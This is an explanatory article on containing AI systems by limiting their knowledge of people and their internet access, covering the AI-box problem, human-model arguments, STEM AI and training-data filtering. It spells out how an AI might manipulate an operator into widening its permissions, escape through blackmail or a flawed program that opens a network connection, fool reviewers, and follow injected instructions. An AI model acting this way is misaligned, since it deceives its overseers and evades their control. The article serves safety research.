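# Limiting what an AI system knows about people and its access to the internet as containment measures

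## What is withheld from the system, and what that is meant to prevent

Containment means limiting what an AI system can receive, send or affect, so that it does little harm even if its goals are wrong. Much of it resembles ordinary computer security. Engineers run the system on an isolated machine, close its network connections and keep logs that it cannot edit. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) surveyed such methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most tasks. They argued that containment has to work before anyone knows the system's goals, because developers learn what a new system can do and what its goals are mostly by running it, and the tests that would show whether running it is safe may themselves be dangerous.

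Even when a system is isolated, somebody reads its output and decides what it may do next. Babcock and colleagues warned that a clever enough system might convince or trick that person into letting it out. One remedy they discuss is limiting the output to a few multiple-choice answers, which they accept would work but would also make the system far less useful.

Another proposal, older than today's chatbots, leaves the conversation open but restricts what the system knows about the people in it. The full version has three parts. First, the developer keeps general knowledge of human behaviour out of the system. Strictly applied, this excludes novels and forum arguments as well as psychology textbooks, since a system can learn about people from all of them. Second, the developer withholds personal data, meaning facts about a particular person, whether someone supplies them or the system infers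 them. Third, the system gets no open connection to the internet. These restrictions are meant to protect both operators and users. Operators run, question or supervise the system and can change what it is allowed to do. Users work with the system but do not control its permissions, so they can be harmed but cannot let anything out.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means using communication to change what someone believes or does, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving someone, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness of theirs.

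Suppose a company runs a coding assistant that may read its code and propose changes but may not deploy them. An engineer who operates the assistant can lift that limit. The assistant could try to persuade her fairly by sending her a log of the month's stalled jobs, with a note on which ones wider permissions would have finished and what might go wrong. She can check the log and refuse if it does not hold up. The assistant could also manipulate her by falsely telling her that two colleagues have already approved its request. It could manipulate her without lying, too, by reminding her every hour that the release is about to fail on her watch, or by putting the request at the bottom of a long list late in her shift, when she approves things unread.

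The definition of manipulation is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow gave in 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses alongside its rivals. One influential rival defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This excludes a teenager openly nagging for a new phone, which most people would still call manipulative. The broader definition is more useful for containment because reminders can wear an engineer down until she widens the permissions, even if she sees what is happening, and the result is the same as if she had believed a lie.

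Usage of "persuasion" also varies. Some philosophers reserve the word for appeals to reason. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, but not for coercion (threats that give a person no real choice). They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client about his body in the same session.

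Fair persuasion can also cause harm. A person can reason well from incomplete information and still do damage. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. The assistant could likewise use the honest log of stalled jobs to gain access it should never have. Withholding information about people from the system would do little to prevent this, because the argument from the log depends on facts about the jobs and hardly at all on facts about the engineer.

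### What manipulation needs

Suppose the assistant tries to get wider permissions by improper means. It first needs a reason to influence its operator. Say that in training it was rewarded for every job it finished, and that it finished more jobs when an operator had given it more access. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define manipulation by AI, counts a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. Persuading operators to grant more access would meet this test. Saying that the assistant "wants" wider permissions doesn't imply that it has feelings. A definition of intent reported in the same paper requires only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

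It also needs a human model, meaning whatever lets it predict how people think, judge or react. El-Sayed and colleagues collect the kinds of regularities such a model would contain. People agree more readily to requests from someone they like, for example, and they weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so a message about what the engineer stands to lose should work better than one about what she might gain.

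The assistant cannot work out from general rules which loss she fears. It needs facts about her, and it finds them in her calendar, which shows a release due on Friday, and in an old message thread in which her manager blamed her for the last delay. Using personal data to fit a message to one person is called personalisation. It does little harm in itself, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, and can even be a duty, since someone with a history of burnout deserves different advice about taking a break. But it also makes manipulation more effective, because fearmongering works better on a person known to be anxious. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much more effective.

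The assistant also needs a channel to the engineer, which it has because the engineer reads its messages in a chat window. Finally, it needs feedback on what worked. If the engineer answers a first message about the team's reputation with a flat no, but answers a second, about Friday, with "how long would you need it for?", the assistant carries on about Friday. El-Sayed and colleagues regard this back-and-forth as part of what makes generative AI a new kind of risk. Unlike a poster or a television advertisement, a chatbot can adjust its approach to the person with every reply, and over a long conversation it can move someone in steps too small to notice.

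The three restrictions bear on these needs as follows.

| What manipulation needs | Restriction that cuts it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to influence the person | None | All of it |
| A model of how people react | No general knowledge of human behaviour | Whatever the system can work out from the people it deals with |
| Facts about the target | No personal data; the internet restriction also stops the system looking people up | What the target gives away in conversation |
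| A channel to the target | No open internet connection, which cuts off outsiders | The channel to whoever reads the output |
| Feedback on what worked | In part, the bans on personal data (no record of past replies) and on internet access (no view of outside reactions) | Replies within the current conversation |

The main limitation of these measures is that they don't remove a system's reason to misbehave. An assistant that stands to gain from wider permissions still stands to gain from them after the developer has filtered its training text, hidden an engineer's calendar and disconnected it from the network. It only lacks the means to act, and it regains some of them if someone later restores web search because the team finds work slow without it. Changing the reason is the task of alignment, the attempt to give a system the right goals.

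*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The company's model Gemini 3 Pro talked with people about public policy, finance or health while covertly arguing for one side. The experimenters gave it a reason to manipulate by writing this goal into its instructions. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques; in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that were also slanted. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and it could change both what participants believed and what they did, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Counting a system's attempts at manipulation is therefore a poor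 guide to how well it would succeed if it had a reason to try, and the restrictions are meant to limit that success.

### Where the reason comes from

In the engineer's case, the reason came from a quirk of training. Such a reason can also arise in other ways, and the restrictions are more effective against some of these than others.

A system may pursue goals of its own, meaning that training left it with an objective that nobody chose or whose consequences nobody foresaw. Babcock and colleagues argue that a wide range of such systems would share some intermediate goals even if their final goals were quite different. A system that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks. It will probably also try to control the test environment, and to affect the outside world if it guesses that there is one. An operator who can grant access is useful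 for nearly all of these aims. The restrictions suit this case best because the system has to build its own understanding of the operator from whatever material it can get.

A system that has learned to win approval or attention, by contrast, may have no plan at all. Developers commonly refine language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. El-Sayed and colleagues note that this can teach a model to project false confidence and to tell users what they like to hear, which is known as sycophancy. The engineer's assistant might have learned that praising her judgement earns high ratings and that expressing doubts earns low ones. She might then come to trust it and widen its permissions, even though it never aimed to get them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which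 looks at language models and at recommender systems (the software that picks the next post or video), concludes that one cannot rule out systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Removing psychology from the training text would help only partly, because the raters would still teach the system what pleases people.

The third possibility is that the reason is someone else's. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the system will read and follow. A bug report, for example, might contain a line telling the assistant to ask the engineer for access to the live servers and to call the matter urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists prompt injection among the attacks on AI systems themselves and describes such attacks as particularly serious where an organisation has built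 the system into sensitive work. Limiting what the system knows about people gives little protection here, because the attacker understands them well enough to write the persuasive words himself. Cutting off internet access helps more because it blocks one route for his text, but the text can still arrive by other routes, such as a bug report in the company's own ticket system.

### How a language model comes to know about people

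Each restriction has to act on one of the routes by which knowledge gets into a system, and a language model has three.

A language model first learns about people from its training text. It is a program that learns to predict how text continues, and its developers train it on billions or trillions of examples, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as coming from across the internet. Each time the model makes an error, training slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. What the model learns about people is stored in the same weights as what it learns about grammar and chemistry, so developers can't delete it like a separate file. To remove it, they can try data filtering, which removes chosen material from the text before training, or unlearning, which alters the trained model so that it no longer shows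 the knowledge.

The second route is the current conversation and any stored memory. The model can use the operator's standing instructions, any attached documents, and everything the person has typed so far. Many products also save notes from earlier conversations and feed them back in later ones. Most of what a system knows about a particular engineer arrives this way, and some of it is implied rather than stated. A reader can infer something about the sender of a message that was sent at two in the morning and contains three apologies, and a model trained on human writing can draw the same inference. Developers can limit this route by controlling what enters the conversation and what the product keeps afterwards.

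A developer can connect the model to tools, which are software that searches the web, opens pages, queries a database or sends mail. Tools let the model fetch facts that were never in its training text, and some let it act on the world outside. Some arrangements fall between a live connection and no access. A frozen corpus is a stored copy of documents that the system can search without a live connection. An allowlist specifies the only network addresses the system may reach.

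In late 2026, developers usually do the opposite of all three restrictions. They train the leading models on enormous amounts of human writing and commonly give them search and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, treats web access as an ordinary component of a product such as ChatGPT. It lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Attempts to limit internet access have sometimes failed, as when agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 got onto the internet without permission.

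## The argument for keeping a system ignorant of people

Most discussion of containment concerns what might get out, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that developers also have to control what gets in. He suggested building any machine of human-level intelligence or above inside a simulated world, where researchers could test it by watching it do as it liked before they let it act in the real one. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing that happened inside the simulation could affect anything outside it. A singularity is a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

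He gave up the ideal almost at once. A system that affects nobody is useless, and even watching it has an effect, because the watchers learn something and may act on it. A truly leakproof arrangement is therefore "impossible, or at least pointless". This matters for safety because the watchers can also connect the system to the internet or give it a robot body. They will be tempted to, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on that access.

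A system that knows about the people who can release it, and can talk to them, may tell them what it would do if released, such as curing diseases or saving people who will otherwise die within months. If the claims are true, this is fair persuasion, and it takes little insight into human nature. A system with some grasp of psychology would have many other approaches. Chalmers thought a machine far more intelligent than humans could work out exactly which messages would get it released.

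Even if researchers forbid conversation, a system that has read human texts can use them to model much of human psychology, and can then behave inside its own world in whatever way will lead its observers to let it out. For instance, it might stage a catastrophe among simulated creatures that decent people could not watch without stepping in. Chalmers concluded that researchers who want a leakproof world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not talk to the system directly or give it anything that would let it learn about them.

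Nobody can follow this rule perfectly, because people design the simulated world and a clever inhabitant can learn about them from its design. For example, a seven-day week would be a clue if nothing in the simulated sky explained it. Chalmers advised removing such quirks, along with any sign that the world had a designer. He still expected that a superintelligence might find clues everyone else had missed, or might plan its exit just because designers could exist.

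Later writers have sometimes repeated Chalmers's pessimism without his recommendation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites his "pointless" remark as evidence of a general view that confinement cannot last. But Chalmers recommended the arrangement as an approximation. He thought it hopeless against a superintelligence but reasonable for early machines, because he expected at least an initial period when researchers could observe a system without giving it control. If they liked what they saw, they could gradually lower the barriers, starting with limited communication. On this view, keeping a system ignorant of people gives researchers time to inspect it. *On Controllability of AI* also describes a proof that no general procedure can decide whether running a program will harm humans, but notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. It leaves open whether developers can keep one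 particular system ignorant long enough to examine it.

### Technical questions and social ones

Chalmers's dilemma is less severe if developers need not hide everything. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information, either in the way it computes or in its answers. Sealing a machine inside a virtual world amounts to classifying everything about the real world, and the paper agrees with Chalmers that such a machine could not help with any real problem. But whoever decides what counts as classified can choose to classify less. The paper deals with what leaks out, but developers can make the same choice about what goes in. If they withhold only facts about people, they can still give the machine all the information about metallurgy it needs.

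Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took this approach in 2012, when they considered how to control an oracle, a system that only answers questions. If operators ask it only technical questions, they can deny it knowledge of human beings. Social and economic questions require that knowledge, so asking them removes the protection. An operator who wants a heat-resistant alloy for a turbine has to supply data on metals, but one who wants to know whether a town will accept a wind farm has to supply a good account of how people respond to noise, money and their neighbours' opinions. The system could use that account to influence the operator.

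Knowledge of people is especially useful to an oracle because it has few other ways to act. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers. It lists ways an oracle might gain more control, including social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers with subtle effects that eventually lead to its release. Most of these depend on knowing people. Blackmail requires a damaging fact about someone, and a bribe has to be something the person values. Answers with hidden effects are an exception. An oracle could recommend a control program for the turbine with a flaw that later opens a network connection. This would mainly require knowledge of networks, so limiting the oracle to technical questions would not protect against it.

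Limits on what a system knows about people are also harder to keep than they sound, because the system learns something about its users from every question they ask. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists leaks of information about the outside world into the system as a weakness of confinement, along with social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access.

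A protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) illustrates the difficulty. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tried to address Chalmers's problem by making confinement more secure. His protocol permits only questions that people could eventually have answered without the system. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take about three years to develop and test. She asks the system which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it leaves little room for a hidden message. A wrong answer would delay the cure by about three years, but she could have made the same wrong choice without the system.

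This protocol lets very little information out, but the system can still learn a lot from the questions it is asked. From this one question, it could learn that the people outside have bodies, that they get cancer, and that three years seems a long time to them. After a few hundred such questions, it would know what they are working on and, from the answers they followed up, how far they trust it. It is also doubtful that many questions worth asking meet the protocol's conditions, or that operators who have had several good answers would keep refusing to ask for slightly more. The claims for the protocol were modest. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped only to give researchers a little more time.

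### Role-played escapes

The argument assumes that a system could talk a person into releasing it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to test this assumption by role play. In each trial he played a confined AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and they communicated by typed messages. Some of the gatekeepers let him out. Chalmers later cited the trials.

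Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments are weak evidence. He ran only a handful of trials, the volunteers knew that nothing dangerous would really escape, and he didn't publish the conversations. The lack of transcripts is a particular problem because nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave way to a good argument, to pressure, or to something Yudkowsky knew about them personally, and the case for ignorance depends on which it was. If a good argument persuaded them, hiding psychology from the system would have made little difference.

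The player in the box was also a human with a lifetime's experience of other people, so the trials could show at most what a system with a similar understanding of people might do. Testing whether ignorance of people helps contain a system would require comparing such a player with one who lacked that understanding. The Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro are much better evidence that a machine can influence people by talking to them, although none of the participants was guarding anything.

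### Why a good-looking answer may prove less

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) begin with the concern that a system that understands people is harder to check. They use "human models" mostly to mean models of what people want or approve of, and imitations of how people think. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as by giving approval after a limited look. A system that learns from approval learns how people judge, and may satisfy them without giving them what they would want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

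In their example, developers use an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. The developers run the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, first on invented city data and then on more unusual data to see whether it copes. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Should the developers now give the system the real city's data?

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far reviewers can trust a good-looking road design depends heavily on whether the system that produced it models people. If the system knows about traffic but nothing about its reviewers, it cannot try to impress them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it does model them, it may have put some of its effort into what they notice. The design might have an attractive map and a ready answer to the obvious objection, while the interchange that will jam every morning appears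 only in an appendix.

They describe this as a loss of independence in the audit. Human modelling raises the mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another) between the system's output and the human judgement that is supposed to check it. They compare it to an exam, where a student who has studied only past papers gets a mark that reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

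Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. It gives the probability that a design is good, given that it looks good:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(looks good | good) × P(good) + P(looks good | bad) × P(bad)]

In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 designs are good, and 180 of those look good to reviewers. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, perhaps 5% of the 800 bad designs, or 40, also look good. A design that looks good then has a 180 in 220 chance of being good, or 82%. If the system understands its reviewers so well that half of the bad designs look good, the reviewers approve 400 bad designs along with the same 180 good ones, and the probability falls to 180 in 580, or 31%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good.

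Kumar and Garrabrant admit that ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. When developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they fail to see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, because it acts only when the developers run another round. If several rounds doubled the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 10%, the probability in the example would fall from 82% to 69%.

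A more serious objection is that the calculation keeps the share of good designs fixed at 20%, when ignorance would probably lower it. A designer that doesn't know that parents travel with pushchairs, or that passengers avoid unlit underpasses, will make more bad transit designs. The table shows the results when this share changes too. In every row, 90% of the good designs look good.

| Invented case | Designs that are good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
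|---|---|---|---|
| System ignorant of its reviewers | 20% | 5% | 82% |
| The same, after rounds of debugging | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| System that understands its reviewers | 20% | 50% | 31% |
| System that understands reviewers and passengers | 60% | 50% | 73% |
| System ignorant of both | 5% | 5% | 49% |

In the last two rows the ranking reverses. The system that understands people fools its reviewers with half of its bad designs, but its approved designs are still more likely to be good because it makes fewer bad ones. To match the original 82%, it would have to get about 71% of its designs right. So the audit argument works best where knowledge of people adds little to the quality of the work, as with an alloy or a mathematical proof. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom drew roughly the same line, although they were worried about escape rather than audits.

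### What happens when something goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about bugs. Developers with a sound theory of how to build a safe system may still implement it badly. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it is then better for the system to have little information about what people care about, because misbehaviour that depends on human preferences is more dangerous than misbehaviour that does not.

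Their toy example is a flipped sign. If programmers mean a system to maximise the number of puzzles it solves but a slip makes it minimise that number, the result is unsolved puzzles. The same slip in a system meant to promote human wellbeing would be far worse, because that system has a detailed account of what people cannot bear and would work to bring it about. The argument concerns only the worst outcomes, and the ignorant system is not necessarily safe, since a machine that pursues puzzles without limit could still use up things people need because it fails to take them into account.

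Kumar and Garrabrant treat manipulation as another way a bug could show up. A good psychological model would help a system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, and so hide what it is doing. They call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that understands people accurately differs only a little in design from one that uses this understanding to exploit them. To write the engineer a clear report, the coding assistant in the earlier example has to predict what she might misread, and it could use the same prediction to slip something past her.

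One can reply that being close to exploiting people doesn't make a system likely to do it, since a model of people gives it no reason to. A version of the argument survives this reply. It holds that keeping a system ignorant of people gives its overseers a limit they have some chance of enforcing through inspection. Overseers who could examine a system's internal workings might learn to tell calculations about physics from calculations about people. If the system's job has nothing to do with people, any sign of calculations about them would be a reason to stop it. If the job requires modelling people, the overseers must instead separate helpful modelling from manipulative modelling, which is a much finer distinction.

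The bug argument also applies to threats from outsiders. If a system accurately represents its operators' values and acts on them, an extortionist can make demands of it by threatening what the operators care about. A system that doesn't care about hostages is immune to this, but few people would want it to make decisions that affect hostages.

Two other arguments from Kumar and Garrabrant are more speculative. Predicting people in enough detail might mean simulating something that can suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that models them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the chance of this only slightly. Both arguments apply to fairly faithful simulations of human minds, and a system could learn that people dislike losing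 money without simulating them nearly that closely.

### Usefulness and the loss of oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their case decisive, and they described difficulties with it. The most obvious is that it isn't clear how people would use a system that knows nothing about anyone to bring about a better future, even if it were superb at proving theorems or building materials atom by atom. The system's owners would have to turn what they want into tasks that make no reference to people, either by hand or with the help of other systems that are just as ignorant.

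Such tasks are hard to write down because an explicit objective nearly always leaves out something people care about. Developers increasingly let systems infer what they meant instead, and inferring what someone meant requires a model of that person. If a system could behave in a vast number of ways, each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. A system that reliably does the right thing across many kinds of work must therefore have absorbed a great many bits, which together amount to a human model, whether or not the developer calls it one. A narrow task requires far fewer. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does valuable scientific work without needing a model of the biologists who use it.

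Even narrow tasks give a system some information about people. The transit problem mentions passengers, and abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever composed them, particularly if the composer chose them to resemble human problems. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result an implicit human model. They concede that copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to perform well on some tasks, and that information about human preferences may be hard to separate from those parts. A developer who accepts worse performance to keep a system ignorant of people also has to worry about rivals who don't.

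The most important objection is that keeping a system ignorant of people limits how they can supervise its training, which reduces safety as well as usefulness. People can score the system's results, for example by comparing a physics system's predictions with measurements, which reveals almost nothing about the people doing the scoring. They can also read through its working and reward the steps that seem sound. This catches problems that results alone would miss, such as a method that gives correct answers in every test but would fail badly outside them. However, it also teaches the system what people find convincing, which it should not know under the audit argument.

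When people judge a system's reasoning, their judgements teach it about people, but how much this matters depends on the system's job. A system that plans advertising campaigns already learns about people from its work, so these judgements add very little. For a physics system, they could be the main source of what it knows about people. Ignorance is therefore easiest to achieve in technical fields, but maintaining it there also requires giving up the most oversight.

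Giving up human oversight could be a serious sacrifice. A system that learns to reason without human guidance has to work by trial and error, and it may settle on methods that nobody can follow. A system that learns under close supervision may instead become good at satisfying its supervisors. These dangers can't be compared on a common scale, and the choice between them depends largely on how well oversight works. Developers have little reason to give it up if they expect to catch most manipulation by inspecting a system's internal workings and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, but they have more reason to keep a capable system away from people altogether if they expect it to defeat those checks. At present, keeping oversight looks more practical, because a developer can add more of it to almost any system, whereas a useful system that knows nothing about people would have to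 be built differently.

The protection also weakens as systems become more capable. A system with goals of its own would usually benefit from more resources, and because people control most resources, it would have a reason to learn about people. If it learned fast enough, it would not stay ignorant for long. Chalmers reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He gave up on confining a superintelligence but still hoped that confinement would work for early machines.

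Developers have some intermediate options. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that certain training methods built around human judges might still work if an automatic and independent source of feedback replaced the judges. Developers could also direct their most capable systems towards engineering and science before sales and politics, which would reduce human modelling without abolishing oversight. But Kumar and Garrabrant leaned towards an all-or-nothing choice. They wrote that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, so developers should probably decide early. Their reasoning suggests that a system with a poor model of people might misunderstand its instructions and still know enough to mislead someone.

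### Systems that have already read about people

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant could still hope to influence which kind of AI would be built first, and they suggested favouring research that made human models less likely to arise by default. They thought a system trained in a virtual world generated by software rules would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on text and video made by people. The leading developers instead trained their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so it matters how much of the argument still applies to those systems.

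Chalmers's quarantine cannot be applied in its original form to a language model, which is trained on human texts. Chalmers wanted to keep such texts out because a capable enough system could work out human psychology from them. A developer also cannot hope to hide from the model that its surroundings have designers, because its training text probably includes accounts of how developers test AI systems, and may well include arguments for keeping such systems in virtual worlds. The developer can still withhold narrower information about who is watching on a given occasion, what they are like and what they can permit.

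Restricting the system to technical questions is also less effective here. The restriction cannot remove knowledge of people that the system already has, so the question about the wind farm no longer undoes a protection. The restriction still limits what the system learns about its current operators. A chemist who asks only about solvents gives the system few chances to influence her and little feedback on which attempts work.

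The audit argument holds up best, as a warning. A system that has read millions of reviews, complaints and referee reports knows a good deal about what impresses reviewers, but the pressure to use that knowledge comes largely from later training. Rewarding a system for human approval pushes it towards whatever reviewers like. If it is instead rewarded when software tests pass, it may learn to game the tests, but it has no particular reason to charm the person reading its work. Developers therefore keep some control over the problem even when the system already has the knowledge.

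Developers can also restore independence by changing the audit instead of the system. In the invented example, the system that understood its reviewers got 400 bad designs past them. Suppose the reviewers now run every approved design through a traffic simulator that played no part in the system's training. If the simulator catches nine in ten of the bad designs and rejects none of the good ones, 40 bad designs remain beside the 180 good ones, and the probability that a remaining design is good returns to 82%. This matches the result of total ignorance without removing any of the system's knowledge. The gain would shrink if developers repeatedly used the simulator's verdicts to correct the system, since the system would then be trained to satisfy the simulator too.

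The argument from bugs applies fully to language models, because their weights already contain information about what people value and fear, and a fault in later training could lead a model to misuse it. The argument from inspection is weaker for these systems. Everything a language model writes involves predicting human writing, so overseers cannot treat signs of thinking about people as a warning. They must instead make the finer distinction between helpful and manipulative uses of the same knowledge, which they would not have to do if the system were ignorant of people.

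The objection about oversight, however, becomes much stronger if a system already understands people in general. The system then learns comparatively little from close supervision, so a developer who gave up supervision would lose a safeguard and leave the system almost as knowledgeable about people. Supervision does still reveal facts about the supervisors themselves, such as which errors they tend to overlook late in the day. No training text from before they took the job would contain these facts, so they are worth keeping from the system even while supervision continues. The original argument would regain more of its force only if the developer removed the general knowledge itself, by filtering the text before training or by unlearning afterwards.

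## Removing knowledge of human behaviour in training

A developer who wants a system without a model of humans can train it on material that has little to do with people, or start with ordinary human writing and try to remove the knowledge of people. Researchers have mostly just sketched the first approach. They have tested the second, but on subjects far narrower than human behaviour.

### Systems that never read about people

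*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would give the system only abstract problems from these fields and get back solutions, such as a proof or the shape of a protein. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not thinking about anything else.

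Hubinger thought that the best possible problem-solver would probably come into conflict with people even if it were ignorant of them, because some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is. The design therefore depends on preventing such goals from developing in training. He hoped that ignorance of people would help, since a system that models agents is more likely to become one.

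Scientific work can reintroduce the knowledge of people that developers removed. As Hubinger noted, a system that considers only scientific problems could still build another model that considers other things. If asked for a better way to predict who will respond to a drug, for example, it might write a learning program that somebody would then run on patients' records. The problems also contain information about people, as the transit example did. If developers left out every problem that mentions people, the system could still design parts such as bearings, but it couldn't design things like lifts that depend on information about their users.

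STEM AI also could not help with alignment, because aligning a system with people involves thinking about people. Hubinger worried that it might produce technology that made advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. He suggested using it for work that might help indirectly, such as copying a human brain into software, but was unsure whether this was possible or would help.

Training in a generated environment goes further by using no human data. The system receives the rules of an artificial world and a score, and it produces a strategy for that world. Kumar and Garrabrant favoured this kind of training for the reasons given in the previous section. It works well for closed games, where programs have reached expert level by playing against themselves. Using the system for a job outside its world reintroduces knowledge of people, because someone has to describe the job and supply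 real data.

A system trained without human data can still learn to deceive if the artificial world it trains in contains other agents with competing interests. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, learned by playing against copies of itself, and it bluffed well enough to beat professional players. Poker allows only a few kinds of move, so this is little evidence of whether such a program could persuade an engineer to do something. But it shows that a system can mislead people in some ways without a model of people in particular.

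### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) considered hiding information about people for a different purpose, to get honest answers. He was concerned with systems that learn to say what a person would say. Suppose a system monitors a chemical plant, and its developers train it on questions that inspectors have already answered. It can score well either by working out whether a valve is leaking or by predicting what the inspectors would write. Predicting the inspectors gives the wrong answer whenever a leak does not show on their gauges, but if that is easier to learn, training may produce a system that does it. A system that knew nothing about inspectors might have to work out whether the valve is leaking.

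In this design, the system receives facts about the plant and gives answers about it. Christiano identified two ways it could still learn about people. First, people leave traces in the things they make. The layout of a control panel, for example, shows which measurements its designers thought important. Christiano thought some information of this kind would inevitably reach the system, which might then end up doing something between honest reporting and imitation. Second, given enough training answers, the system can infer how the inspectors picture the plant, even if the developers have carefully hidden everything else about them.

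Christiano's broader worry was that this approach is "security through obscurity", because it relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He strongly preferred methods that would still work if the system had a good model of people and of its own training. Still, he thought hiding information about people defeats some specific arguments that honesty is hard to train. He wrote that he would return to the idea if other approaches failed, but that he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

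The discussion beneath his post considers whether training could force a system to forget facts about people. A second program would search the system's internal states for these facts, and training would penalise the system whenever the search succeeded. This would work for a random number that the second program could get only from the system. But the second program could learn facts about people for itself, so its right answers would not show that the system knew them. If developers gave the second program too little time or computing power to learn these facts, the system might be able to disguise its knowledge.

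A 2024 proposal would let a system learn about people but leave it unable to talk to them. Developers would translate a training corpus into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, and train a scientific model only on the translation. A separate, narrow translator would pass messages between the model and its users, but only those relevant to the task, such as designing medicines. Nobody speaks Sumerian today, so the model would find no online community to approach. The proposers offered the scheme as an idea to consider and did not vouch for its details.

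Translating the training data into Sumerian would hide the original language but keep the content. If the corpus were as varied as an ordinary one, it would include novels and family quarrels, from which a model could learn how people behave. The protection therefore depends entirely on the translator, which could faithfully pass on instructions for a medical experiment that also had a harmful side effect. Computer code and mathematical notation need little translation, so the translator would offer less protection there. Sumerian also lacks words for modern things such as paracetamol. If the model obtained even a modest number of matching Sumerian and English passages, it could begin to learn English. The scheme would also make it harder for developers to read the model's written reasoning, which is one way to catch a system that is planning something.

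### Filtering the training text

For language models that learn from ordinary writing, the most direct method is data filtering. Developers build a classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and discard every document that scores above a chosen threshold. They then train a new model from scratch on the rest, because filtering has no effect on a model already trained on the text.

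Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data at Anthropic. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that they prompted with a description of what to flag. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means a classifier catches every harmful document and flags no harmless ones. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

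They also trained a model on text filtered by both methods. Surprisingly, it did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspected that the invented test documents differed too much from real ones. A classifier's score on test documents is therefore weak evidence of what a model will learn from the filtered text.

With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because a model that guesses gets 25%, Chen and colleagues measured the change against that baseline:

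(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The study found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. It did not test how easily further training would bring the knowledge back.

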